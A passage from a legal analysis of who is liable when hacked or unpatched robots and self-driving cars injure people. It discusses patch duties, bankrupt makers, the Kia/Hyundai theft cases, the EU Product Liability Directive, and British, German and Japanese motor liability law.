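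The earlier examples suggest that the owner's duty would depend on the machine. Replacing a €1,000 mower to avoid €10 of expected harm a year would be excessive, but the householder could take it off the internet and might lose only the ability to start it by phone. The delivery company's 200 robots created €20,000 of expected harm for each week they ran with a known flaw. If no patch ever comes, that adds up to about €1 million a year, or €208,000 with remote control switched off. The company could defend running the robots for a few weeks while it arranged replacements, but not for years.

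Ending support does not clearly end a maker's liability in the EU. Under the EU directive, a maker keeps control of a product while it is able to supply updates, and it still has its source code and engineers when the support period expires. Microsoft, for example, kept producing patches for Windows 10 after support had ended. On a literal reading, a maker that could still patch a dangerous flaw cannot argue that the lack of an update arose after the sale and is no longer its responsibility.

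Makers would reply that this makes a support period almost meaningless and would tie them to their products for as long as they stayed in business. Courts could better deal with that objection through the test of defectiveness, which takes account of how the maker presented the product. If a robot's box clearly stated that security updates would stop in 2034, and the robot warned its owner when they did, people could expect less of it in 2036. That argument is more convincing against an owner who read the box than against a pedestrian who never saw it. The right to compensation under the directive also normally expires ten years after the particular machine reached the market, unless the victim has started proceedings, so someone injured by a 15-year-old robot tractor will usually be too late to claim.

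### When the maker has closed

If the maker has gone bankrupt, there may be nobody for the owner to ask for a patch or for the victim to sue. Three company failures show how differently this can affect owners.

The American electric carmaker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, after building about 11,000 of its Ocean cars. The leasing company American Lease agreed to buy more than 3,000 unsold ones, then learned that Fisker could not simply move the cars' data and connections to a server it did not own. American Lease had to negotiate separately for software and cloud support. As a fleet buyer, it could afford to do this, but individual owners had to organise themselves into an association.

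Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. It stopped making the device in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. More than 350 people had received its retinal implants. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that patients were struggling to get repairs and information. Replacing or removing the device would require surgery, and patients who disconnected it would lose the sight it gave them.

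Embodied, which sold an $800 robot companion for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie relied on the company's servers for conversation and would have been nearly useless without them. Embodied then released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run a replacement server on a home computer if their robot had received a final update from the company.

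None of these was a hacking case, but each shows what a security patch would need. One common proposal is escrow, in which the maker deposits its source code with an independent agent who releases it if the maker fails. Bellovin points out in *Who Pays?* that the code alone is not enough. The agent would also need the documentation and a complete build environment, meaning all the tools that turn the code into working software, and new engineers would need time to understand the code. Updating a connected machine usually also requires the digital keys that prove an update is genuine and a server to send it. Fisker's difficulties suggest that the server can be the hardest to replace.

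Escrow works best for expensive machines with a few large owners, who can share the cost of hiring engineers. It would help 200 hospitals with the same surgical robot more than 20,000 households with the same mower. Even then, someone should periodically test the deposit by building the software from it. Otherwise, the owners may discover that it is incomplete after the only people who could complete it have left.

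Publishing the software, as Embodied did with OpenMoxie, is cheaper and lets volunteers help. But attackers can read it too, and most owners will never install a fix that requires running their own server. Publishing is safer if the maker first sends a final update that closes the known flaws and lets the machine work offline. A maker should prepare that update while it still has money, since a company in bankruptcy has little reason to pay engineers to write it.

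The directive limits the liability of people who take over an abandoned product, and without those limits few would risk repairing one. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a patch does not become liable under it. A business that substantially modifies old robots and resells them counts as their manufacturer, but a security patch alone would not normally make it one.

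### Paying the victim of an abandoned machine

Someone harmed by a defective product whose maker has gone bankrupt should first look for a solvent company elsewhere in the supply chain. Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. If the product's maker was based outside the EU, the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU can also be liable. If there is neither, the victim can turn to the company that handled at least two of storage, packing, addressing and dispatch for the product. A shop becomes liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A well-known European maker is still easy to identify after it goes bankrupt, so suing the shop would not help.

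As a last resort, Article 8(5) of the European Union's directive allows countries to use an existing compensation scheme for the sector or create a new one, preferably without public money. Such a scheme covers victims who cannot get compensation because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or because none of the companies can be held liable under the directive. This could include the bystander hurt by an unpatched mower, if the maker has a defence and the owner has no money. But countries do not have to have a scheme, so the article gives victims no right to be paid.

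The cost of such a scheme could be modest. Suppose a country has a million robot mowers, 50,000 of them from makers that have closed, and each of the 50,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being hijacked and injuring someone. At €100,000 per injury, the expected five injuries a year would cost €500,000. A levy of €0.50 a year on every mower would cover this, and makers could collect it in advance as €5 on a mower expected to last ten years. The estimate could be badly wrong if one attack took over all the abandoned mowers at once, so the scheme would need reserves or reinsurance.

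Another drawback of a flat levy is that careful makers pay for careless ones. Bellovin raises a similar problem with a "software superfund" for patching old products, since it is not obvious whom to tax. A country could charge less to makers that have insurance or a tested escrow deposit, because their customers are less likely to need the scheme. It could also spend part of the money on engineers to patch abandoned machines, which might prevent more injuries than the same money could compensate. Article 8(5) mentions only compensation for injured people, so a country would have to fund patches under its own law.

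## Judging how much the attacker's crime changes

A maker or owner who left a vulnerability open will usually argue that the attacker caused the harm. If a court treats the attacker's crime as a superseding cause, the maker or owner is not liable for that harm, even if they were careless. To decide, courts generally ask whether the risk of such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless.

In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a customer's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and took jewellery and clothes. The decorator had to pay for the loss because thieves are the reason for locking a door. He probably would not have been liable if he had carelessly left a paint pot on the stairs and the thief had thrown it at a neighbour, because the danger of a pot on the stairs is that someone will trip over it.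 Section 449 of the American *Restatement (Second) of Torts* has the same rule. A crime does not free a careless person from liability if the likelihood of that crime helped make the conduct careless.

This test usually favours the victim of a hacked machine. A security patch exists to keep intruders out, so a maker who withheld one, or an owner who ignored one, can hardly argue that the intrusion was unforeseeable. The test still limits which harms they are liable for. A pedestrian hit by a hijacked delivery robot suffers the kind of harm the patch was meant to prevent, but if the hijacker sells the robot and the buyer uses its battery to start a fire a year later, a court could well find the fire too remote from the missing patch.

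### Keys left in cars

American courts have disagreed for decades about how much a thief's crime changes the liability of an owner who left the key in a car. Two state supreme courts reached opposite results in 1954.

In *Ney v. Yellow Cab Co.*, a Chicago taxi driver left his cab unattended with the engine running. A thief stole it and hit another vehicle. An Illinois statute required drivers to stop the engine and remove the key, and the court read it as a safety law that protected other road users as well as owners. Breaking the statute was therefore evidence of negligence. The court treated whether the company should have foreseen the theft and the crash as a question of fact, and it upheld the judgment against the company.

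In *Richards v. Stanley*, a thief took a car whose owner had left the key in the ignition on a San Francisco street, and injured a motorcyclist. Justice Traynor, who later wrote *Maloney v. Rath*, held that the owner was not liable to the motorcyclist. He reasoned that she could lawfully have lent the car to anyone who seemed able to drive, and that she had no reason to think a thief would drive worse than a friend. A city ordinance required drivers to lock their cars, but its terms barred its use in civil claims like this one.

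The two courts disagreed about whether leaving the key is careless only because the owner might lose the car, or also because thieves tend to crash. Under the second view, the motorcyclist's injury is one of the risks that make leaving the key careless.

A year later the California court limited its own rule in *Richardson v. Ham*. Young men who had been drinking started an unattended bulldozer, could not stop it and abandoned it still moving. It crashed through a house and injured the people inside. The court held that the bulldozer's owner did have a duty to secure it, because bulldozers do enormous damage when out of control and attract curious people who cannot drive them.

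A hijacked robot seems more like the bulldozer than the car. Owners don't lend 500-kilogram delivery robots to anonymous strangers online, so Traynor's comparison with a friend who borrows the car does not work. A remote attacker may also want to hurt someone, whereas most car thieves just want a ride.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The largest modern test of these ideas involves cars that thieves could start with a USB connector. *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), an order from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out the cities' allegation that Hyundai and Kia sold 25 models between 2011 and 2022 without engine immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the correct electronic key. In late 2020, teenagers calling themselves the Kia Boyz began posting videos that showed how to break a window, remove a plastic cover under the steering column and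 turn the ignition switch, often in under a minute.

The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) cites a report that only 26 per cent of the Hyundais and Kias sold in the United States in 2015 had immobilisers, compared with 96 per cent of other makers' cars. In the Twin Cities, thefts of the two brands rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022.

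The thefts resembled attacks on unpatched machines, although the thieves did not hack any software. The makers sold cars with a weakness, outsiders published videos showing how to exploit it, and the free software upgrade arrived in 2023, after thefts had surged. The upgrade blocks the method in the videos when the driver locks the car with the key fob. About a fifth of the affected cars could not take the upgrade.

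Evidence on how well the software upgrade worked is mixed. The states alleged that thieves often got round it, and Fortune (2025) describes a man whose car was stolen seven times after a software fix. But the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research body, found in 2024 that theft claims were 53 per cent less frequent for upgraded cars. It also found that few of the eligible cars had the upgrade.

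### How the courts treated the thieves

Hyundai and Kia made the traditional argument in their *Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Governmental Entities Complaint* (2023), where they called the thieves' acts "unforeseeable superseding causes" and said that their designs complied with federal anti-theft rules. This argument has had limited success.

People injured by the thieves had the most direct claims. In November 2023 a 15-year-old driving a stolen Kia Optima ran a stop sign in Ohio and killed Matthew Moshi, according to *Kia Theft Lawsuit Appeal Successful in Matthew Moshi Case*. Another teenager in a stolen car severely injured Donald Strench. A federal trial court dismissed both product liability claims. It relied on Ohio decisions that generally don't hold owners liable when thieves steal and crash their cars, and applied the same reasoning to the manufacturers, according to Justia.

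In September 2025 a divided Sixth Circuit revived the litigation in *Moshi et al. v. Kia Motors Am., Inc., et al* (2025). Konnath (2025) reports in *6th Circ. Backs Liability Theory In Kia, Hyundai Car Theft Suits* that the court found "theft-related accidents" could be among the hazards that make a car's design defective. This is close to the reasoning in *Stansbie*. If a design is defective because thieves can easily take the car and crash it, a thief who does so can hardly be an unrelated cause. The court did not find either maker liable.

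Ohio law may therefore hold the maker of an easily stolen car liable but not an owner who leaves the key in a car. This is defensible because the owner makes one car easier to steal once, while the maker chooses the design for millions of cars, sees the theft figures and can change it. A householder and a robot maker differ in much the same way.

Cities had a harder case because they sued over the cost of policing and accidents. In June 2025, a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* to let the negligence claims proceed under Wisconsin and Ohio law. The decision sets no precedent. The carmakers had argued that nobody has a duty to protect others from criminals unless there is a special relationship, such as that between a jailer and a prisoner. The majority replied that the cities were relying instead on the ordinary duty to design and sell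 cars carefully.

That distinction helps a claimant more against a maker that shipped vulnerable software than against an owner, who designed nothing. The owner can argue that failing to install a patch is a failure to protect strangers from a criminal, and that the common law is reluctant to impose liability for such failures. The claimant's best reply is that the owner was running a dangerous machine among those strangers, and anyone who does that must take reasonable care.

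The Ohio cities' success on this point helped them little, because eight days before the appeal ruling the trial court had held that Ohio's product liability statute barred five cities' negligence claims, according to Patti (2025), in *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia*. Bridget Bade, the dissenting appeal judge, would have stopped the negligence claims because the federal anti-theft standard deliberately lets makers choose among devices, and in her view a state court cannot take that choice away by requiring immobilisers. The same objection could arise over software if a federal safety rule let makers choose their own protections.

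New York's position is still unclear. Its highest court ruled in 2001 that gun makers owed no duty to the relatives of people shot with their guns, partly because there could be thousands of claimants and their connection to the makers was remote. The Ninth Circuit thought the car cases might differ because the cities alleged a flaw in the product itself, and it asked the New York court to decide. The New York Court of Appeals accepted the question in September 2025 (*City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc*, 2025), but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026. Kansas City's share of a nationwide settlement will go to a violence prevention fund, but the city did not disclose the amount, according to *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026).

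The cities' claims also show how far the consequences of one weakness can spread. In 2022 Minneapolis linked thefts of the two brands to 265 motor accidents, 36 robberies, 13 shootings and five homicides. A crash by a teenage thief is more directly related to the risk that makes an easily stolen car dangerous than a planned shooting from the same car is, because the gunman could have used another vehicle.

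Insurers are seeking more than $1 billion for what they paid policyholders. In November 2023 the trial judge, James Selna, found that their complaint sufficiently supported the claim that the lack of anti-theft devices on 14.3 million cars made thefts foreseeable (Insurance Journal, 2023). He also rejected the argument that insurers should bear the loss because they had collected premiums to cover the risk of theft.

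On 14 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived about 200 insurers' claims against the South Korean parent companies of Kia and Hyundai. The ruling concerned whether American courts have jurisdiction over the parents, and it sent part of that question back to the trial court, according to Santiago (2026), in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*. It did not decide whether the thieves' crimes excuse the makers. The judges noted that the parents fitted immobilisers as standard to the same models in Canada, which will make it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen thefts.

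Owners settled their class action against Hyundai and Kia early, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the settlement in January 2026. Clough (2026) values it at $145 million in *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*, while Columbia Gorge News puts it at more than $200 million. A separate settlement with 35 attorneys general in December 2025 requires the companies to offer every affected owner a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition. They estimate that the offer could cost over $500 million.

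### Owners who skipped the upgrade

The appeals described above were about the makers' conduct, so the judges did not have to decide whether an owner was careless to ignore the upgrade. The states' settlement comes closest to penalising those owners. It offers up to $4.5 million in restitution, and victims of a car theft or attempted theft on or after 29 April 2025 can claim only if they had installed the software or had an appointment to do so. Owners who ignored the upgrade can still get the metal sleeve, but they cannot claim this restitution for the theft. The parties negotiated this term, so it is not a court's finding of fault.

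If a court had to decide, causation would be a close question. If the upgrade prevents 53 of every 100 thefts, an owner's failure to install it was slightly more likely than not a cause of a given theft. Evidence that the thief used the method from the videos would strengthen the case against the owner, and evidence of a different method could defeat it.

A bystander suing the owner would also have to deal with the key-in-car decisions. An Ohio owner could argue that if a driver who leaves the key in the ignition owes the thief's victims nothing, an owner who misses a software upgrade owes an attacker's victims nothing either. The owner's position is weaker in Illinois, but the statute in *Ney* was about engines and keys, so the bystander would have to persuade the court to extend its reasoning to software.

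### Cars that nobody had hacked

Whether a crime has happened yet also matters, because American federal courts hear a claim only from someone with an actual or imminent injury. Two groups of car owners failed to meet this requirement, which is called standing.

In *Cahen v. Toyota*, owners sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors because hackers could allegedly take over their cars' brakes and steering. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2017, finding the danger too speculative because nobody had hacked such a car outside a controlled test. The owners also said they had overpaid for insecure cars, but they offered no concrete facts showing that the weakness had lowered the cars' value.

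*Flynn v. FCA* arose from a 2015 demonstration in which two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a *Wired* journalist was driving it on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles for a software patch, and owners sued, saying they would have paid less if they had known of the flaw. In 2022 the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled against them. Overpaying for a product can count as an injury, but once Fiat Chrysler challenged the facts, the owners needed evidence that they had overpaid. They instead relied on the allegations in their complaint.

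Owners of vulnerable machines could therefore succeed if they proved a fall in resale value, for instance with sales data from before and after the flaw became public. Thousands of real thefts, as in the Kia and Hyundai cases, make such a loss much easier to show than one demonstration by researchers. In the EU, owners like those in *Cahen* and *Flynn* could not recover under the Product Liability Directive, which excludes damage to the defective product itself, and would have to rely on their rights against the seller.

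### The European rule on third parties

For injured people, the EU directive is much clearer than American law about how the attacker's crime affects liability. Under Article 13(1), a maker's liability is not "reduced or disallowed" when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

Article 8(1) of the 1985 directive already prevented courts from reducing a maker's liability because of a third party's acts, so people injured by older machines are protected too. The 1985 text mentioned only reduction, which left makers some room to argue that a serious crime broke the causal link completely. Lawmakers have made that argument very difficult by adding "or disallowed" and the example of hacking.

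Article 13(1) applies only if the defect also caused the damage, so a missing patch does not help a claimant if the attacker logged in with a stolen password. The claimant might argue instead that the robot should have required a second proof of identity, but that is a different defect and needs its own evidence.

### Is the careless owner a third party?

Suppose an owner ignored a patch, an attacker took over the mower, and a neighbour was hurt. The attacker is plainly a third party. The directive does not define "third party", so we can only infer that the owner is one too, though the inference is strong.

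Article 13(2) allows a reduction only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom the injured person is responsible. The neighbour is not responsible for the mower's owner. Recital 55 describes third parties as people other than the businesses that may be liable under the directive, and a private owner fits that description. The same recital mentions a negligent failure to install updates, but only by the injured person. If lawmakers had wanted an owner's neglect to reduce a bystander's compensation, the recital was the obvious place to provide for it.

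On this reading, a child hurt by the family mower could recover in full from the maker even if a parent had ignored the patch for months, unless a national court found a way to count the parent's fault against the child. A florist hurt by her own delivery robot after an employee postponed the patch might recover less, because she may be responsible for the employee. National law decides whose fault counts against whom, so the outcomes could vary by country.

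Article 13 matters only once a maker is liable, so the maker's better argument is the defence that the defect arose after the sale. Under the inference about third parties, the neighbour's award would not be reduced, but the neighbour could still lose the claim against the maker altogether.

If the neighbour sues the owner instead, national law decides whether the attacker's crime frees the owner from liability. Under German road traffic law, a car thief normally becomes liable in place of the car's keeper (the person who runs the car, usually its owner). But the keeper stays liable too if their own fault made the unauthorised use possible, for example because they left the key in the ignition. A court could reason the same way about a keeper who knowingly left a dangerous vulnerability open.

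## Applying the special rules for cars

Germany, Britain and Japan have each adapted their motor liability rules to self-driving cars. Applying all three sets of rules to the same accident is the easiest way to see how they differ.

In March, the maker of a privately owned self-driving car releases a security update for a flaw in the car's remote connection. The screen warns that the car is not safe to use without the update, but the owner keeps postponing it. In June, while the car is driving the owner to work, an attacker uses the flaw to take control of it. The car injures a pedestrian and then hits a wall, injuring the owner.

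Hardly anyone owns such a car yet. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit in April 2026. A Level 4 car drives itself under set conditions and needs nobody ready to take over. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for Level 3 systems, which let the driver look away but may require them to take over. Both companies announced in early 2026 that they were dropping these systems because of high costs and low demand. The answers below therefore come from statutes and official reports, and courts may read them differently.

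### United Kingdom

Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to anyone who is hurt. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the owner was careless or that the car was defective. No policy term can reduce the pedestrian's compensation, but the pedestrian's own carelessness can. The Act covers only cars that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely.

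The injured owner can also claim from the insurer, but section 4 allows the policy to exclude or limit that claim if two conditions are met. The accident must result directly from a failure to install a safety-critical update, and the owner must have known, or ought reasonably to have known, that the update was safety-critical. On the same conditions, an insurer that has paid the pedestrian can recover the money from the owner as far as the policy provides. Even without an exclusion, the owner's claim can still be reduced under the ordinary rules on contributory fault.

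Section 4 could also apply to other members of the household, because an "insured person" is anyone whose use of the car the policy covers. If someone has made software changes that the policy forbids, a family member who is not the policyholder is affected only if they knew the changes were forbidden. The Act has no such protection for missed updates, and it does not specify whose failure to install an update counts. Suppose a husband saw the warning on the screen, but only his wife's account could authorise the update. Read literally, the section would let the insurer refuse his claim and might let it recover the pedestrian's compensation from him. A court would probably avoid this result by holding that only someone who could have installed the update can fail to do so.

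### "Safety-critical" and "direct result"

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, an update is safety-critical if using the car without it would be unsafe. This definition is close to circular, and the Act does not set a level of risk or specify who decides.

The definition works well enough for an update that stops a car from misreading red lights. It is harder to apply to a security update, because a car with an open vulnerability drives normally until someone attacks it. If the chance of an attack that injures someone is 1 in 10,000 a year, some people would call the car unsafe and others would not. A court could reasonably ask whether a careful person who knew about the flaw would let the car drive itself before installing the update. That question involves much the same weighing as the Hand formula. The answer could change if attackers start using the flaw, even though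 the update is the same.

The maker's label is good evidence of what the owner should have known, but it does not settle whether the update was safety-critical. A maker that labels every update safety-critical protects itself but teaches owners to ignore the label. Makers may also avoid the term because it sounds like an admission that the car was unsafe when sold, which makes it hard for the insurer to prove that the owner should have known the update was safety-critical. It would be better if a regulator or an independent body decided which updates qualify and published the list.

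In the example, the warning on the screen makes the owner's knowledge easy to prove. The owner would do better to rely on the words "direct result" and argue that the crash resulted directly from the attack and only indirectly from the delay, because the attacker's deliberate crime came between the missing update and the crash. The exclusion would still have a purpose under this reading, because it would apply to missing updates that correct the car's own driving.

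The insurer can rely on the reasoning of *Stansbie v Troman*, since a security update is meant to stop exactly this kind of crime. It can also cite *Wayne Tank* (1973), in which the Court of Appeal held that if a loss has two effective causes and the policy excludes one of them, the insurer need not pay. The insurer probably has the better argument, but courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, and Parliament could have left out the word "direct" if it had wanted any causal link to be enough.

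### A gap for remote control

The 2018 Act poses a more serious problem for the pedestrian because it defines a car as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. An attacker who steers the car from a laptop is an individual controlling it, so on a literal reading, section 2 does not apply and the pedestrian loses the guaranteed payment. If the attacker had instead planted code that made the car swerve by itself, the insurer would have to pay.

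There seems to be no good reason for the pedestrian's compensation to depend on the attacker's technique. A court might avoid this result by reading "individual" to mean someone lawfully using the car, or by holding that the accident began when the attacker interfered with a car that was still driving itself. Otherwise the pedestrian would have to rely on other law, for instance by suing the owner for negligence or the maker over a defect.

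The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers in Britain, may not fill the gap. A Japanese government panel studying foreign law heard that the bureau did not then cover automated-driving accidents caused by cyberattacks, according to the panel's minutes, MLIT's *第3回ロボットタクシー導入等に向けた自動運転における自賠法上の損害賠償責任に関する検討会 【議事要旨】* (2025). A panel member asked for more detail on Britain's plans.

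The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would close much of this gap. Its second schedule changes the definition so that a car is driving itself if it is travelling with an authorised automation feature engaged. This covers an attacker who sends false commands while the feature is engaged, but may not cover one who switches it off and then drives the car remotely.

### What else the 2024 Act changes

The 2024 Act leaves civil claims by other road users mainly with insurers under the 2018 Act, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. It also creates an "authorised self-driving entity" for each authorised car. This entity will often be the car's maker, and the government must set requirements designed to give it general responsibility for ensuring that the car can still drive itself safely and legally.

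This makes it harder for a maker to treat an unpatched car as the owner's problem. If the car is no longer safe without the update, the entity should do more than send reminders. It could keep the self-driving feature from starting until the owner installs the update, while still letting the owner drive the car by hand.

The government will also be able to suspend a car's authorisation if the car stops meeting the test. It can do this without the usual notice if the entity no longer exists, which partly addresses the problem of makers that have closed. A suspension ends the legal permission to rely on the feature, though it leaves the software unpatched. It doesn't appear to end the insurer's liability, because section 9 lists the purposes for which a suspended car no longer counts as authorised, and claims under the 2018 Act are not among them. A victim could therefore still be protected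 if the person using the car did not know about the suspension.

Most of this is not yet in force. The official text, updated to 11 June 2026, still showed all of Part 1, including the authorisation scheme, as not in force. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the rules on permits for self-driving taxis and buses mostly came into force on 15 May 2026, and restrictions on marketing terms such as "self-driving" follow on 7 January 2027. A call for evidence that included cyber security closed in March, but the government had not responded by late July. Ministers cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, on which the government was consulting until September. The *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* aims to put the Act into effect in 2027. Until then the 2018 definitions still matter,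 including the one that may leave the pedestrian unprotected.

### Germany

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car is strictly liable for injuries and property damage that arise from its operation, and the pedestrian can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain, the Act doubles the usual ceiling on this liability for automated driving, to €10 million for personal injury.

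The keeper escapes this liability in cases of force majeure, which does not normally include technical defects or mistakes by the car's automation. German courts reserve force majeure for events that nobody could have foreseen or prevented even with the utmost reasonable care. An attack through a flaw that an update would have closed three months earlier does not qualify, even though it comes from outside the car.

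The exception for unauthorised use in section 7(3) fits better. It makes a car thief liable in place of a blameless keeper, so whether it covers hacking depends on what it means to "use" a car. An attacker who steers the car through traffic is using it as a thief does, but remotely. One who disables the brakes has sabotaged the car but hardly used it, so the keeper would remain liable under the general rule. An attacker who feeds the sensors false data so that the car chooses the wrong lane falls between these two cases.

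In the example, the keeper is liable by any of these routes. If the attacker did not "use" the car, the keeper is strictly liable. If the attacker did use it, the keeper is still liable because their fault in ignoring the update made that use possible. The meaning of "use" matters much more if the keeper installed every update and the attacker found an unknown flaw. The pedestrian might then lose the strict claim against the keeper because the attacker took full control, but would have kept it if the attacker had taken only partial control.

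Verkehrsopferhilfe, a German compensation fund, can help people whom a driver injures deliberately. It might plausibly also pay someone injured when a remote attacker takes over a careful keeper's car, but lawmakers designed the fund with drivers in mind, and it is uncertain how it would treat such an attack.

### German maintenance duties

Section 1f of the Road Traffic Act gives the keeper of a Level 4 car extra duties, including regular maintenance and a check each day before the car sets off. A keeper who carelessly breaks them can be liable under the Civil Code as well as under section 7. A Civil Code claim requires proof of fault but has no €10 million ceiling, so it is worth making after a very serious accident.

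The regulation that implements these rules also requires a full inspection every 90 days, following the maker's operating manual. That interval is sensible for worn parts but very long for a security flaw, since AI can now help an attacker study a published fix and work out within hours how to exploit the flaw. A keeper who waited for the next inspection to install an urgent update would follow the timetable but could still be negligent. The daily check is more useful if the maker's manual tells keepers to confirm the software version and look for warnings.

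A company with a depot and technicians can realistically meet these duties. A commuter would find them demanding, and German law currently allows Level 4 cars to operate only in approved areas, so their keepers are more likely to be companies. The keeper of an ordinary private car has a simpler duty not to let anyone drive it if the keeper knows, or should know, that it does not meet the vehicle rules. A government bill introduced in early 2026 would replace the Act's term "highly or fully automated" with "automated".

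The Act also requires a Level 4 car to protect its radio links and, if someone gains unauthorised access to them, to enter a "minimal-risk" state by stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. If the car in the example was a Level 4 car and kept driving under the attacker's control, the pedestrian would have a good argument against the maker. For a car sold after Germany's new product liability law takes effect, the court would presume a defect if the car breached a mandatory safety requirement of this kind.

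A keeper's own insurer can recover much less from them than in Britain. If a keeper knowingly increases the danger, for instance by driving on worn-out brakes, the insurer can recover part of what it paid the victim, but compulsory insurance rules normally limit this to €5,000. Knowingly using a car with a dangerous unfixed flaw could also count as increasing the danger. Section 7 does not cover the keeper's own injuries, so the keeper would need separate accident cover or a claim against the maker.

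### Japan

Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 makes the person who controls and benefits from the running of a car (the *unkō kyōyōsha*, usually the owner) liable if the car kills or injures someone else. To escape liability, the owner must prove that the owner and any driver took proper care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction. In practice this comes close to strict liability.

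A study group set up by the transport ministry (MLIT) considered hacking in its 2018 report, *自動運転における損害賠償責任に関する研究会 報告書*. It started from the law on stolen cars. If an owner has looked after the car properly and a stranger steals it, the owner no longer controls the car or benefits from its use, so is not liable. The victim can instead claim from a state scheme that also compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. The group thought the same scheme should pay when a stranger hacks a car and takes over the driving. The state could then recover the money from the maker if a defect had made the hack possible.

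An owner who leaves a car for a long time with the key in it, somewhere anyone can reach it, may remain liable for what a thief does with it. MLIT applies the same reasoning to hacking: an owner who breached the duty to inspect and maintain the car by not taking necessary security measures "may" be liable. MLIT's two-page summary, *自動運転における損害賠償責任に関する研究会 報告書（概要）*, excludes such cases, without qualification, from those the state scheme should cover.

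The wording on updates is also tentative. In a separate passage on the owner's duty of care, the 2018 report suggests that maintenance could come to include updating the automated driving system's software and data, and having the car repaired when the system indicates that it needs repair. A footnote adds that what counts as a breach may change as the technology develops. Ignoring a clear safety warning for three months is a very strong case of neglect, so the owner in the example would probably be liable, though an owner who missed one notice during a busy week might not be.

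Oddly, a badly injured pedestrian may be better off if the owner ignored the update. In Japan, compulsory insurance and the state scheme both pay up to ¥30 million for a death, ¥40 million for the most severe disabilities and ¥1.2 million for other injuries. If the owner was careful, the pedestrian may get only what the scheme pays, unless the maker or attacker can be made to pay more. If the owner was careless, the pedestrian can also claim the rest of the loss from the owner, who often has voluntary insurance for larger claims.

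The theft comparison also has the same limit as section 7(3) in Germany. It fits when an attacker takes over the driving, because the owner loses control of the car, but not when the attacker only cuts the car's data connection. The study group thought that an automated car should be able to cope with a lost connection or wrong map data, for example by stopping safely at the roadside, and that a car that could not might have a structural defect. If it did, the owner would be liable even after installing every update.

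Compulsory insurance covers harm to other people, so an injured owner cannot claim from it. The study group preferred to leave the owner's losses to voluntary personal injury insurance and to claims against the maker or seller. About nine in ten people with voluntary motor insurance already had this personal injury insurance.

### Japan's robotaxi report

In April 2025 a second panel reviewed these conclusions for driverless taxis. Its report, MLIT's *ロボットタクシー導入等に向けた自動運転における自賠法上の損害賠償責任に関する検討会 報告書* (2025), kept the 2018 approach because the technology had not changed enough to justify a new one. Privately owned Level 4 cars were not yet in use, so the panel left them for later.

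It was firmer about updates than the 2018 report. A taxi company that hires a contractor to run its driverless cars must instruct and supervise the contractor on updating software, maps and other outside data. If the contractor is careless about an update, the company cannot prove that it took proper care and loses its defence. This is close to the Californian rule in *Maloney v. Rath*, under which a driver was liable for a garage's careless work on her brakes.

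The panel also wanted victims to know easily whom to claim against. It concluded that they should claim against the transport company, not the contractor, and that passengers are never liable as operators merely because they chose the destination. A private owner has no contractor to supervise, but the report strengthens the case that maintaining a self-driving car in Japan includes updating it.

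### The three results compared

| Question | United Kingdom | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the pedestrian if the owner ignored the update? | Owner's insurer | Keeper's insurer, up to €10 million under section 7 | Probably the owner's insurers, then the owner |
| Who pays the pedestrian if the owner was careful? | Owner's insurer | Uncertain if the attacker steered the car | State scheme, up to its limits |
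| Can the owner claim for their own injuries? | Yes, unless the policy excludes the claim | Not under section 7 | Not from compulsory insurance |
| Can the insurer recover from a careless owner? | As far as the policy allows | Normally up to €5,000 | Generally not for carelessness alone |

The British column assumes that a court would treat the hacked car as driving itself. On that assumption, Britain protects the pedestrian best, because the payment doesn't depend on how careful the owner was. Britain could also be the harshest on the owner, because a policy could let the insurer recover the full cost of a lifelong injury from someone who dismissed an on-screen notice. Germany's €5,000 limit shows that a country can penalise neglect without risking the owner's financial ruin, and British insurers could write a similar limit into their policies.

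All three systems would work better if fewer cars stayed unpatched. The maker can do more to reduce that number than an insurer can after a crash.

### Makers' duties under UN Regulations 155 and 156

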